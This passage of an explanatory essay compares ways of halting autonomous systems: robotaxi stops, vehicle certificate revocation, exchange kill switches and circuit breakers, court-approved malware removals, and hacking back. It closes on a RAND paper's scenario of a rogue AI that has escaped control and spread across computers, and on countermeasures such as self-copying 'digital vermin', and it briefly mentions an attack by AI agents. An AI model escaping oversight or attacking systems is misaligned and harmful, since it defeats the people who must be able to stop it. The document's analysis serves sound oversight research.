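Waymo eventually suspended its service and directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. These cars had also stopped, but at the kerb instead of in a junction. California's rules define a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue, but they do not specify where the car should be.

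The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years that the engineering standard behind the term needs a minimum requirement. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says the San Francisco jams show why, and suggests that a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably should not count as fully able to handle its own failures.

An order to leave an area is therefore usually safer than an order to freeze. But a geofencing message might not have cleared the streets that night, because a car waiting for a remote worker to approve its next crossing can't leave until the approval comes. Smith also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars had to move first. An instruction for every car to leave would not have specified which ones.

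Communication could also fail. The outage knocked out mobile networks along with the traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A geofencing message has to travel from the official to the company and then to the car, and an earthquake could cut both links when it is most urgent.

A stopped driverless car can still be a problem if people nearby can't tell whether it will stay stopped. SFMTA's letter, sent two days before the outage, describes firefighters who reached an overturned vehicle and found as many as five or six driverless cars lined up close to it. They had no quick way to confirm from outside that the cars would not move, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the injured. The DMV had dropped a proposal to require an exterior indicator showing when a car would remain stopped.

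The letter also describes driverless cars that came too close to an emergency scene and then could not leave because responders or their equipment were too near. The companies' field staff took up to 90 minutes to get to some scenes. A good stop order would need to reach the cars before they got that close.

Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce needless stops, but a car that crosses without a human check may make an error that a person would have caught. The new rules had not settled the matter by summer 2026. KQED reported that city supervisor Bilal Mahmood had submitted a letter of inquiry about a traffic breakdown on 4 July, three days after the emergency provisions took effect.

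### Fake ambulances and false messages

People have been faking emergency priority for years. Many traffic-signal pre-emption systems respond to a light on the emergency vehicle that flashes at a set rate, and a small transmitter can copy the flash. In 2006 police in Longmont, Colorado, ticketed a driver who had used one to turn lights green on the way to work. A federal law passed in 2005 had made unauthorised use of such a transmitter a crime. Receivers in newer systems accept only signals with a valid code and record which vehicle sent them.

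Messages between cars would offer more ways to cheat. A driver in a hurry could modify a car to announce itself as an ambulance, or to report a nonexistent obstacle so that others slow down. Digital signatures prevent some of this. Each car signs its messages with a secret key, and a certificate from a trusted authority confirms that the key is valid. The certificate can also list the claims its holder may make, so a junction can reject a request for emergency priority from an ordinary car.

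But a signature only proves that a message came from a car with a valid certificate. A car with a faulty sensor, or one whose owner has tampered with it, can still sign a false message. Other cars therefore need a way to report that car and, eventually, to ignore its messages.

### Revoking a certificate without following the car

The simplest system would give each car one permanent certificate and cancel it if the car misbehaved. But anyone with a few roadside receivers could then record the certificate as the car passed and work out where its owner had been. The security credential management system that carmakers developed with the US Department of Transportation is designed to allow revocation without making every car easy to track.

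Each car receives 20 short-lived certificates for each week and switches between them as it drives. Two certificates from the same car look unrelated to a listener at the roadside.

The system also splits information between organisations so that none can match a certificate to a car on its own. A registration authority knows which car is applying for certificates but cannot read the finished ones. A certificate authority signs them without knowing which car they are for. Two linkage authorities each contribute half of a number that goes into every certificate.

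The halves come from secret seeds that change every week. If $s_i$ is one authority's seed for a car in week $i$, the next week's seed is

$$s_{i+1} = H(s_i),$$

where $H$ is a one-way function, meaning that it is easy to compute forwards and practically impossible to reverse. The number in the car's certificate $j$ for that week combines one value from each authority's seed:

$$v_{i,j} = f(s_i, j) \oplus f(t_i, j).$$

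Here $t_i$ is the second authority's seed, $f$ turns the seed and the certificate's position into a number that looks random, and $\oplus$ combines two numbers so that neither number alone reveals the result.

Suppose a car starts reporting imaginary obstacles in week 30. Nearby cars detect that the reports don't match their own sensor readings and send the messages to a misbehaviour authority. If the evidence is strong enough, the authority asks the other organisations to combine what they know. It then publishes the car's two seeds for week 30 on a revocation list. Every car with the list can calculate the numbers in that car's certificates for week 30 and all later weeks, and ignore any message that carries them. The registration authority also refuses to issue the car new certificates.

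Nobody can use the published seeds to work backwards to week 29, so the car's earlier journeys stay private. But anyone with the list can recognise the car on later journeys for as long as it keeps transmitting, so a false stop harms the owner's privacy as well as the car's ability to coordinate.

A car with 20 valid certificates could also file false complaints, posing as 20 witnesses to try to get an honest rival revoked. The misbehaviour authority therefore needs to check whether several reports came from the same car, which it can do using the linkage numbers if the other organisations cooperate.

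Revocation also restricts a car less than it would an AI agent that can act only through its accounts. The car can no longer negotiate right of way, but its engine and brakes still work. Other cars have to rely on their own sensors to avoid it, and if it needs to come off the road, someone else has to stop it.

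## Exchanges that halt trading programs

A modern exchange is mostly a set of computers that match orders to buy with orders to sell. Programs belonging to rival firms send many of those orders, far faster than a person could review them. Because every order passes through the exchange, it can stop one firm's program from trading there, halt trading in one share, or halt the whole market.

### Who can stop an order

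Suppose a fund's program malfunctions and buys the same share thousands of times. In the United States, five controls might stop it:

| Control | Holder | Trigger | When trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | The trading firm | The firm's own limits or judgement | When the firm chooses |
| Pre-trade checks | The broker | An order that looks wrong or exceeds a limit | At once, for orders that pass |
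| Cancelling one member's orders | The exchange | A malfunction, a breached limit or the member's request | When the exchange readmits the member |
| Price bands | The exchanges jointly | A share's price stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | After about five minutes, by auction |
| Market-wide halt | The exchanges jointly | A fall of 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day | After 15 minutes, or the next day at 20 per cent |

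A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. A firm can use it to stop its own trading program, while the other controls let someone outside the firm stop it.

A fund that isn't a member of an exchange trades through a member broker. Some brokers used to let high-speed traders send orders to the exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The broker must now block orders that appear erroneous or that the customer is not allowed to place. With limited exceptions, these checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the customer can't turn them off.

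An exchange can also cancel the orders of a single member. Several US exchanges let a member, or the clearing firm that guarantees its trades, choose a level of exposure at which this happens automatically.

Price bands, which US exchanges call "limit up-limit down", protect one share at a time. The system averages the share's price over the past five minutes and forbids trades too far above or below that average. For most large companies the limit is 5 per cent during most of the day. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. When the lowest offer to sell drops to $38, the market has 15 seconds to recover. If it doesn't, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause that applies everywhere. The exchange then holds an auction, collecting orders and choosing the single price at which the most shares can trade.

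The market-wide halt, or circuit breaker, takes effect when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, falls far enough in a day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges' own study, explains the rules. If the index closed at 7,000 yesterday, trading stops for 15 minutes when it falls to 6,510 today, and for another 15 minutes if it reaches 6,090. At 5,600, trading stops for the rest of the day. Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close.

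The European Union divides these powers similarly under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, which has applied since 2018. A technical standard called RTS 6 requires firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders on every venue at once. They must also check the price and size of each order before sending it, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

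RTS 7, the companion standard for trading venues, gives three grounds for cancelling a member's orders: the member asks because it is technically unable to cancel them itself, the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or the venue or a regulator has suspended the member. Venues must also be able to halt trading after sharp price moves, but each sets its own thresholds, and the EU has no equivalent of the American thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 per cent.

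### Five seconds in the flash crash

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, described what followed in a joint report. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes that report at length.

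The program aimed to sell contracts at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume and caused the program to sell faster. If trading doubles from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, a program with this rule raises its sales from 4,500 to 9,000, even if no new investor wants to buy.

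By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. Buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading for five seconds.

CME had built the safeguard, a pause in trading, for cascades of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The futures industry association FIA explains that traders can enter new orders during the pause for the exchange to match with the waiting ones.

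Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally". The exchange had an interest in saying so, and a single recovery can't prove that prices would have kept falling without the pause. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the seller's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not happen because the seller stopped. Buyers must have come back, and the pause gave them a moment to do so. The recovery was incomplete, however. CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders than before were waiting in the market.

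CME paused trading in its futures, but individual shares kept trading. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The market-wide circuit breakers were not triggered, according to SEC findings collected in Benzinga's *SEC Report*.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute trading pause for any covered share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes. Price bands, which later replaced this rule, work better against absurd prices because they block trades at those prices, whereas the earlier rule took effect only after the price had moved.

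### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program cost Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software update meant for eight servers. A technician copied the new code to only seven of them, and nobody checked the work.

The eighth server still held an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg broke a customer's order into small ones and sent them out until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the system without retesting Power Peg. The new update then reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, Power Peg started again, with no counter to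 stop it when a customer's order was complete.

Knight's server received 212 small customer orders and made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in roughly 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

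Knight also had no procedure for halting the order router when it malfunctioned. Its engineers looked for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

Disconnecting the router would have prevented further losses but left customers' orders unfilled, and Knight's staff would have had to accept that before they understood the fault. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the program ran, so even a brief stop that proved unnecessary would probably have cost much less than waiting for a diagnosis.

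A halt triggered by price would have been a poor substitute for disconnecting Knight. Of the 154 stocks involved, the SEC identified 37 that moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. In many of the others, Knight's program could keep losing money without moving the price that far. A limit on Knight's total exposure would have caught the problem across all 154 stocks.

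Rule 15c3-5 already required such a limit, but Knight was its own broker, so the firm running the program was also responsible for stopping it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. Exchanges later introduced more kill switches of their own, which can still work when a member's internal controls have failed.

### Halts that did harm

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A fall of 5 per cent in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of opening, and its loss reached 7 per cent a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, saying its harms outweighed its benefits.

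The thresholds were too close together. After the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day, so anyone who needed cash had a strong reason to sell at once. In the American system, the market has to fall another 13 percentage points after the first halt before it closes for the day.

The circuit breaker was one reason for the fall, but investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Shares rose about 2 per cent on 8 January, the first day without the circuit breaker, but by then the regulator had announced new limits on those sales.

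On 24 August 2015, halts in individual securities caused a different problem in the United States. Exchange-traded funds hold baskets of shares, and investors trade the funds themselves like shares. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

On the morning of August 24, 2015, safeguards delayed the opening of nearly half the New York Stock Exchange shares held by exchange-traded funds, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Without current prices for many shares, dealers struggled to value the funds' holdings, and some funds' prices collapsed. The price bands then triggered 1,278 halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, or about three each. While a fund was halted, dealers could not trade it to bring its price back in line with the value of its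 holdings.

Other trading depended on the shares that had not opened, much as the parked train at Lac-Mégantic depended on its locomotive to hold it in place. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the SEC found opening procedures and trading rules had made the day worse. But the damage was uneven, and 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no halts. Exchanges have since changed the rules so that other venues wait for a share's main exchange to hold its reopening auction before they resume trading it.

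### Do traders rush to beat a halt?

China's regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders hurry to sell as a halt gets closer, and so bring it on. Suppose the American market is down 6.5 per cent and a fund has to raise cash within the next ten minutes. A halt at 7 per cent would make that impossible, so the fund sells now. If enough funds do the same, their selling triggers the halt.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a circuit breaker lowers share prices and makes them more volatile, which raises the chance of reaching the threshold that halts trading. But traders might also hold back near the threshold, expecting better prices once everyone has had time to think, and only data can show which effect is stronger.

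The first US market-wide halts, on 27 October 1997, looked like a case of the magnet effect, but ordinary panic could also have caused them. The Dow Jones index lost 554 points that day, or 7.18 per cent, according to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). The rules paused trading at a fall of 350 points and again at 550. After the first pause, the index took less than half an hour to reach the second threshold, which ended the day's trading.

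A fixed number of points was also a bad measure, because share prices had risen so much that 350 points was only about 4.5 per cent. Regulators switched to percentages the next year. When the exchanges' working group reviewed the rules in 2021, it cited past experience with low triggers as a reason not to lower the first threshold from 7 to 5 per cent.

Studies of individual shares have reached different results on whether prices speed up as they approach a daily limit. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) found that they did on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, with weaker evidence for the lower limit than for the upper one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such effect in Spain. A Taiwanese share could not trade beyond its limit for the rest of the day, whereas a Spanish share that hit its limit went into a short auction. This may explain the difference, since traders have more reason to fear waiting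 a whole day than a few minutes.

The market-wide halts of March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, provided better data. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before these halts, and that selling pressure eased on average afterwards. However, according to Investment Executive, the same research found that firms normally ready to trade were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single share.

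The working group likewise concluded that the March halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Both studies came from organisations with an interest in the answer, as the group consisted of representatives of the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, advised by large trading and investment firms. The S&P 500's record on the four days is less clear:

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Fall by the close |
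|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. Bad news kept coming, and a pause isn't meant to hold prices up, so this doesn't mean the halts failed. Most of the halts came early in the day, which weakens the case against a magnet effect, where traders rush to sell as a threshold gets closer. The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening, too soon for anyone to see it approaching during the session. Only the halt on 18 March followed hours of normal trading. American halts don't seem to cause such a rush, but the evidence comes from very few cases. The danger is probably greater where thresholds are close together and a halt can last all day, as in China.

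### The falls of 2025 and 2026

American exchanges began piloting the current market-wide thresholds in 2012, and the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made them permanent. The S&P 500 nearly triggered them on 4 April 2025, when it fell 6 per cent after the United States announced new tariffs.

The sell-off in AI shares in autumn 2026 did not get as close. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, according to The Next Web. *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) called that day a "wipeout" for shares tied to AI data centres. The S&P 500 lost 3.7 per cent on 20 November (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*). Neither fall triggered a market-wide halt.

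*BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 was by then more than 10 per cent below its record. This didn't affect the circuit breaker, which compares the index only with the previous day's close. Investors can lose a great deal over several weeks without a halt, because the rule is meant to slow only sudden falls.

The same worries about AI did stop trading in South Korea. Its exchange halts the market for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, stays more than 8 per cent below the previous close for one minute. It did so on 6 November, when the index fell 8.55 per cent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kospi's 8.55% Plunge and Circuit Breaker* (2026). The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported that a halt on 29 July was the eighth of the year.

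Korea's threshold is higher than the first American one, but two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, dominate its index. Shares in both fell by nearly 10 per cent on 6 November. A concentrated market can frequently reach a threshold that a broad market rarely reaches, so a country that copied the American threshold might halt trading more often than the United States does.

### Why trading firms accept being stopped

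A trading firm can calculate each morning the exact index level at which the market will halt, and prepare its programs for it. Afterwards it can check from public prices whether the halt followed the rules. Exchange staff don't have to judge whether investors are panicking or who is to blame. Circuit breakers for AI agents would need a comparable number to trigger them, but an agent's misbehaviour seldom produces one.

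When the threshold is public, traders can rush to trade before it is reached. Some European venues have kept their exact limits confidential. A 2024 amendment to MiFID II requires venues to publish the circumstances that lead to a halt and the principles behind their limits, but not the exact numbers, which American exchanges publish.

A market-wide halt also applies to every firm at once, so a firm can't use it to shut out a rival while continuing to trade. A fund that urgently needs to sell suffers more than one that was planning to buy, but the exchange doesn't choose who suffers.

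Most halts are short, and everyone knows in advance how they will end. The reopening auction gives all traders the same price, whereas an abrupt restart would favour the firms with the fastest connections. After the 2020 halts, CME arranged for stock index futures to resume five minutes before shares, so that share traders would have a recent price to go by. The working group also recommended that certain firms take an annual test to confirm that they can receive a halt message and send orders again afterwards.

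Exchanges earn fees when people trade, so they have little incentive to halt trading too often. They might be tempted to wait too long, but the automatic threshold prevents that. The SEC must also approve their rules, so an exchange can't quietly change a threshold to suit its largest customers.

Cancelling one member's orders has fewer of these protections. It singles out one firm, may depend on someone's judgement that a program is malfunctioning, and need not end at a set time. Firms accept it partly because they agreed to the exchange's rules when they joined, and partly because the exchange does not normally trade against them. A rival with the same power could cancel a competitor's orders just before a profitable trade and claim they looked like a malfunction.

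## Disabling programs on other people's computers

An exchange can halt a trading program because the program's owner accepted the exchange's rules and every order passes through the exchange's computers. Neither is true of a malicious program criminals have planted on a stranger's computer. Few people mind if the criminals lose their program, but removing it means changing a machine that belongs to someone else, who often doesn't know it is infected.

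### The worm that tried to help

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file. Microsoft had published a patch in July, but many owners had not installed it. About a week after Blaster appeared, a second worm, called Welchia or Nachi, entered computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster and tried to download Microsoft's patch.

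Welchia damaged some of the machines it was supposed to fix. Redmond Channel Partner's *White Hat Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (2003) reported a warning from the security company Symantec that the worm made Windows 2000 machines unstable by crashing one of their services. The worm also weakened the security of every computer it entered by installing a file-transfer server.

Welchia's search for new machines did more harm. Each copy sent test messages to long lists of internet addresses to see which answered. If 10,000 copies each test 100 addresses a second, they send a million messages a second, many of them to computers that never had Blaster. The traffic overwhelmed networks and disrupted check-in at Air Canada, and some administrators shut down parts of their own networks to clean up. They could not ask the author to stop the worm, because nobody knew who the author was.

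From 1 January 2004, Welchia deleted itself when an infected computer restarted. Brent Van Dussen, who had tracked the worm since August, estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 per cent of infected machines by then. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, Van Dussen (2004) told other network operators that traffic returned to normal once the rest had restarted. Many owners evidently leave a harmful program running for months, which is the best argument for letting somebody else remove it.

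### Clean-ups with a court's permission

Police have since removed malicious software from strangers' computers more carefully. *Gefangen im Netz* (Bertram, 2022), a talk by a Frankfurt prosecutor, describes the legal basis for a German-led operation against a program called Emotet. The US Justice Department (2021) announced an operation against web shells on mail servers, and in January 2025 it announced another against a program called PlugX.

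| | Emotet, 2021 | Web shells, 2021 | PlugX, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | German courts, with parallel action abroad | A US court | A US court, through nine warrants |
| What police removed | Emotet's running program and its ability to restart | One hacking group's web shells | PlugX |
| Machines affected | More than 50,000 by the German count | Hundreds | About 4,258 US computers and networks |
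| How owners learned | From internet providers | By email from the FBI, or from providers | From internet providers |

The Emotet malware turned computers into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that criminals control remotely. The infected computers regularly fetched updates from the criminals' servers. In January 2021 police took over those servers and replaced the update with a file of their own, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The criminals could no longer reach computers that had downloaded the police file.

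The police file left Emotet in place until 1 p.m. on 25 April. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, used the three months before then to collect evidence and identify infected systems so that their owners could clean them fully. According to an analysis quoted in SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, the uninstaller only deleted the two entries that made Emotet start automatically, tried and failed to move Emotet's file, and closed the program. The inactive file stayed on the computer.

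Estimates of the number of machines differ. The Justice Department counted about 1.6 million internet addresses that appeared to belong to infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* put the number of computers cleaned at roughly one million. The German figure covers systems that police redirected to their own servers. Part of the gap may be because one computer can use several addresses over nine months.

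Hackers had left web shells, small scripts that let them get back in, on servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email program. Owners removed thousands of them, but hundreds remained at the end of March 2021. The FBI copied each remaining shell, then used the shell to send the server a command to delete only that file. The bureau did not tell the owners beforehand or get their consent, according to SearchSecurity's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*.

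The FBI did not patch the flaw that had let the hackers in or search for anything else the hackers had installed. Patching would have protected the owners better, but it would have changed software they relied on and might have taken a company's email offline. The Justice Department urged owners to do both themselves, so it mattered that the FBI's emails reached them.

PlugX, malware that hackers backed by the Chinese government used to steal information, had a built-in command for deleting itself. The French security company Sekoia discovered and reported the command. The FBI tested it to confirm that it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect their content, then obtained the first warrant to use it in August 2024.

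In all three operations, police sent their commands through the malware's own channel, which reached only computers that already had the malware, so police didn't need to search the internet as Welchia had. The commands were also narrow, and a court had approved the operations in advance.

The operations still had weaknesses. The German order combined the seizure of evidence with technical measures and covered systems police had not yet discovered. Netzpolitik's *Emotet-Takedown* calls the shutdown of Emotet a great success but argues that the BKA probably exceeded its powers and that the measures need legal review. A 2026 bill published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, would give federal police explicit powers to ban the operation of a computer system, block its traffic, and delete or alter dangerous data on it.

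The effect on the gang was temporary. In November 2021 Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2021), warned that a new version of Emotet was spreading to computers already infected with another program, TrickBot. Emotet had been a major distributor of TrickBot, and the police uninstaller did not remove other malware. Police may therefore have only partly cleaned some of the machines that helped Emotet return.

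### Microsoft and the five million names

A court's permission is a weaker safeguard if the judge hears only one side. No-IP, a service run by the company Vitalwerks, gives a fixed name to a computer whose internet address keeps changing, so its owner can find it from elsewhere. People use it for home servers and security cameras, but criminals also used it to keep track of hijacked machines.

In June 2014 Microsoft secretly asked a federal judge in Nevada for control of 23 of No-IP's domains. It planned to have its own servers answer every request for a name under those domains, blocking the malicious names and passing the rest through. The judge agreed, but Microsoft's servers failed to handle the traffic, normally billions of requests a day. Nearly 5 million names stopped working, and 1.8 million websites and devices became unreachable, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover*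 (2014).

EFF, an American digital rights group, said Microsoft was after just over 18,000 malicious names, which means about 280 harmless names were cut off for each malicious one. Microsoft blamed a "technical error", according to eWeek's *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*. The Register (2014) reported that the seizure seriously disrupted the criminals, but police did the same to Emotet without cutting off millions of bystanders.

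Microsoft justified the secrecy by arguing that the criminals would move to another service if they heard about the case. That was a good reason to hide the case from the criminals but not from No-IP, and Microsoft later accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved. EFF argues that No-IP could have corrected Microsoft's suggestion to the judge that the domains might have no innocent users. No-IP could also have said how much traffic to expect.

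No-IP says that a quick email to its abuse team would have been enough, and that many of the names on Microsoft's list were already inactive. No-IP had its reputation to defend, but asking would have taken Microsoft little effort. Microsoft began returning the domains after two days, and the two companies settled.

### Why victims may not hit back

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, or to damage one deliberately by sending it harmful code. It has an exception for lawfully authorised police and intelligence work but none for victims. A bank under attack may block the attacker, disconnect its own machines and cancel stolen passwords, but it may not break into the attacker's server, even to delete its own stolen files. Amazon has invoked the Act against an unwelcome shopping agent.

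Supporters of "hacking back" think this leaves victims helpless, and the court-authorised operations provide some evidence for their view. In September 2023, according to Courthouse News, Sekoia found the server that controlled PlugX, but the first American warrant came eleven months later. Police have too few people to pursue most intrusions, and many attackers live in countries that will not extradite them. A victim often has the freshest evidence and the strongest reason to act. Attacks by AI agents, such as the one on Hugging Face in July 2026, could make waiting for a warrant even more harmful.

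The main objection is that the computer sending an attack often belongs to another victim. The Justice Department explained that the servers distributing the Emotet malware were typically hijacked web servers whose owners appeared to know nothing about it. Suppose a gang takes over a clinic's server and uses it to attack a bank. The bank's records show the clinic's address. If the bank disables that server, the clinic loses its appointment system and the gang moves to another hijacked machine.

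A person at the bank might make the same mistake, but could also look up the address and phone the clinic first. A program that retaliates within a second leaves no time for that. The gang could also attack through a competitor's server to get the bank to knock the competitor offline. And if the clinic had a similar program, it might treat the bank's retaliation as a new attack and attack the bank in return.

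In a 2014 interview with *Wired*, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described an NSA programme called MonsterMind that would detect cyberattacks from abroad and block them automatically. It could also strike back with no human involved. Snowden warned that an attacker in one country could route an attack through another, causing the United States to hit the wrong target, perhaps a hospital. The programme would also have needed to analyse nearly all internet traffic entering the country. The public account rests on Snowden's description, so it is unclear how far the NSA got with the programme.

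Congress never passed the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. The bill would have given private victims a defence against prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, monitor their behaviour or disrupt a continuing attack. Victims would have had to notify the FBI first. They could not have destroyed other people's data or endangered public safety, and the innocent owner of a computer they entered could still have sued them.

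These conditions addressed several objections, but the bill still relied on defenders to distinguish an attacker's computer from an innocent person's computer that the attacker was using. Often a defender can only do that by getting inside the computer. The bill would have worked better for a careful investigator who had weeks to work than for a company trying to stop an attack in progress.

A bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in August 2025 would let the president commission private parties to act against foreign cybercriminals, reviving the letters of marque with which governments once licensed privateers to seize enemy ships. The president, rather than each victim, would decide who may strike. But a licence does not help its holder work out whose server is behind an attack, and a firm that earned money from each strike would have a reason not to check too closely.

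Sekoia found a way to remove PlugX but let national authorities decide whether to use it. This suggests a more modest role for companies, which can often supply the skill and evidence without also having the power to act.

### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan has given the state the power to disable attacking servers. Its parliament passed the law on 16 May 2025, and it takes effect in stages, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan’s New Active Cyber Defense Law*. Since 1 October 2026, police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, have been able to enter a server that is the source of an attack and neutralise it before it does damage. TV Asahi (2026) reported that until then Japan had mostly responded after someone discovered the harm.

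An independent commission oversees the system. It must approve data collection and the neutralisation of servers in advance, according to Security Affairs' *Japan passed a law allowing preemptive offensive cyber actions*. In an emergency that leaves no time for approval, officials may act and notify the commission afterwards. This exception could become routine, because nearly every attack in progress can look like an emergency.

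*New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* explains that the Japanese government may analyse technical data, such as internet addresses, transmission times and the text of computer commands, but not the content of private messages. Critics doubt that this distinction is so clear, since enough technical data can identify a person. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* adds that it is unclear how effective or independent the commission will be.

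Japan's government gained the power to disable servers more than a year before the power to gather much of the evidence. It cannot use its new authority over communications data until 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, officials depend more on other sources, including the incident reports that operators of critical infrastructure must now submit. A victim's report can show which server an attack came from but may not show whether the server's owner is the attacker or another victim.

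In November 2026, after a wave of data breaches at large companies and government agencies, Japan's government announced an emergency security package (Associated Press, *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks*, 2026). Three days later, *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (2026) reported that the government was considering extending monitoring to communications within Japan, which the law had excluded.

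Many attacking servers are abroad, where the commission's approval carries no legal authority. Recorded Future expects that Japanese officials may act against systems on machines that hosting companies rent out. If officials disabled a shared machine, other customers could lose service, as No-IP's customers did. Japanese law requires officials to consult the foreign minister before acting overseas, but the machine's foreign owner has no part in the decision.

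### Software to hunt a rogue AI

All these operations dealt with programs that did roughly what their makers intended. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research institute RAND, considers a scenario in which an AI has escaped everyone's control, has spread or is about to spread to computers around the world, and threatens a catastrophe. The paper examines three things the United States could do quickly and alone: set off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, shut down the internet, or release software against the AI.

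Vermeer thinks software is more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative, and describes two versions. The first, "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. It would not need to find the AI. Unlike Welchia, which overloaded networks by accident, digital vermin would deliberately overload computers, including those that people needed for other work.

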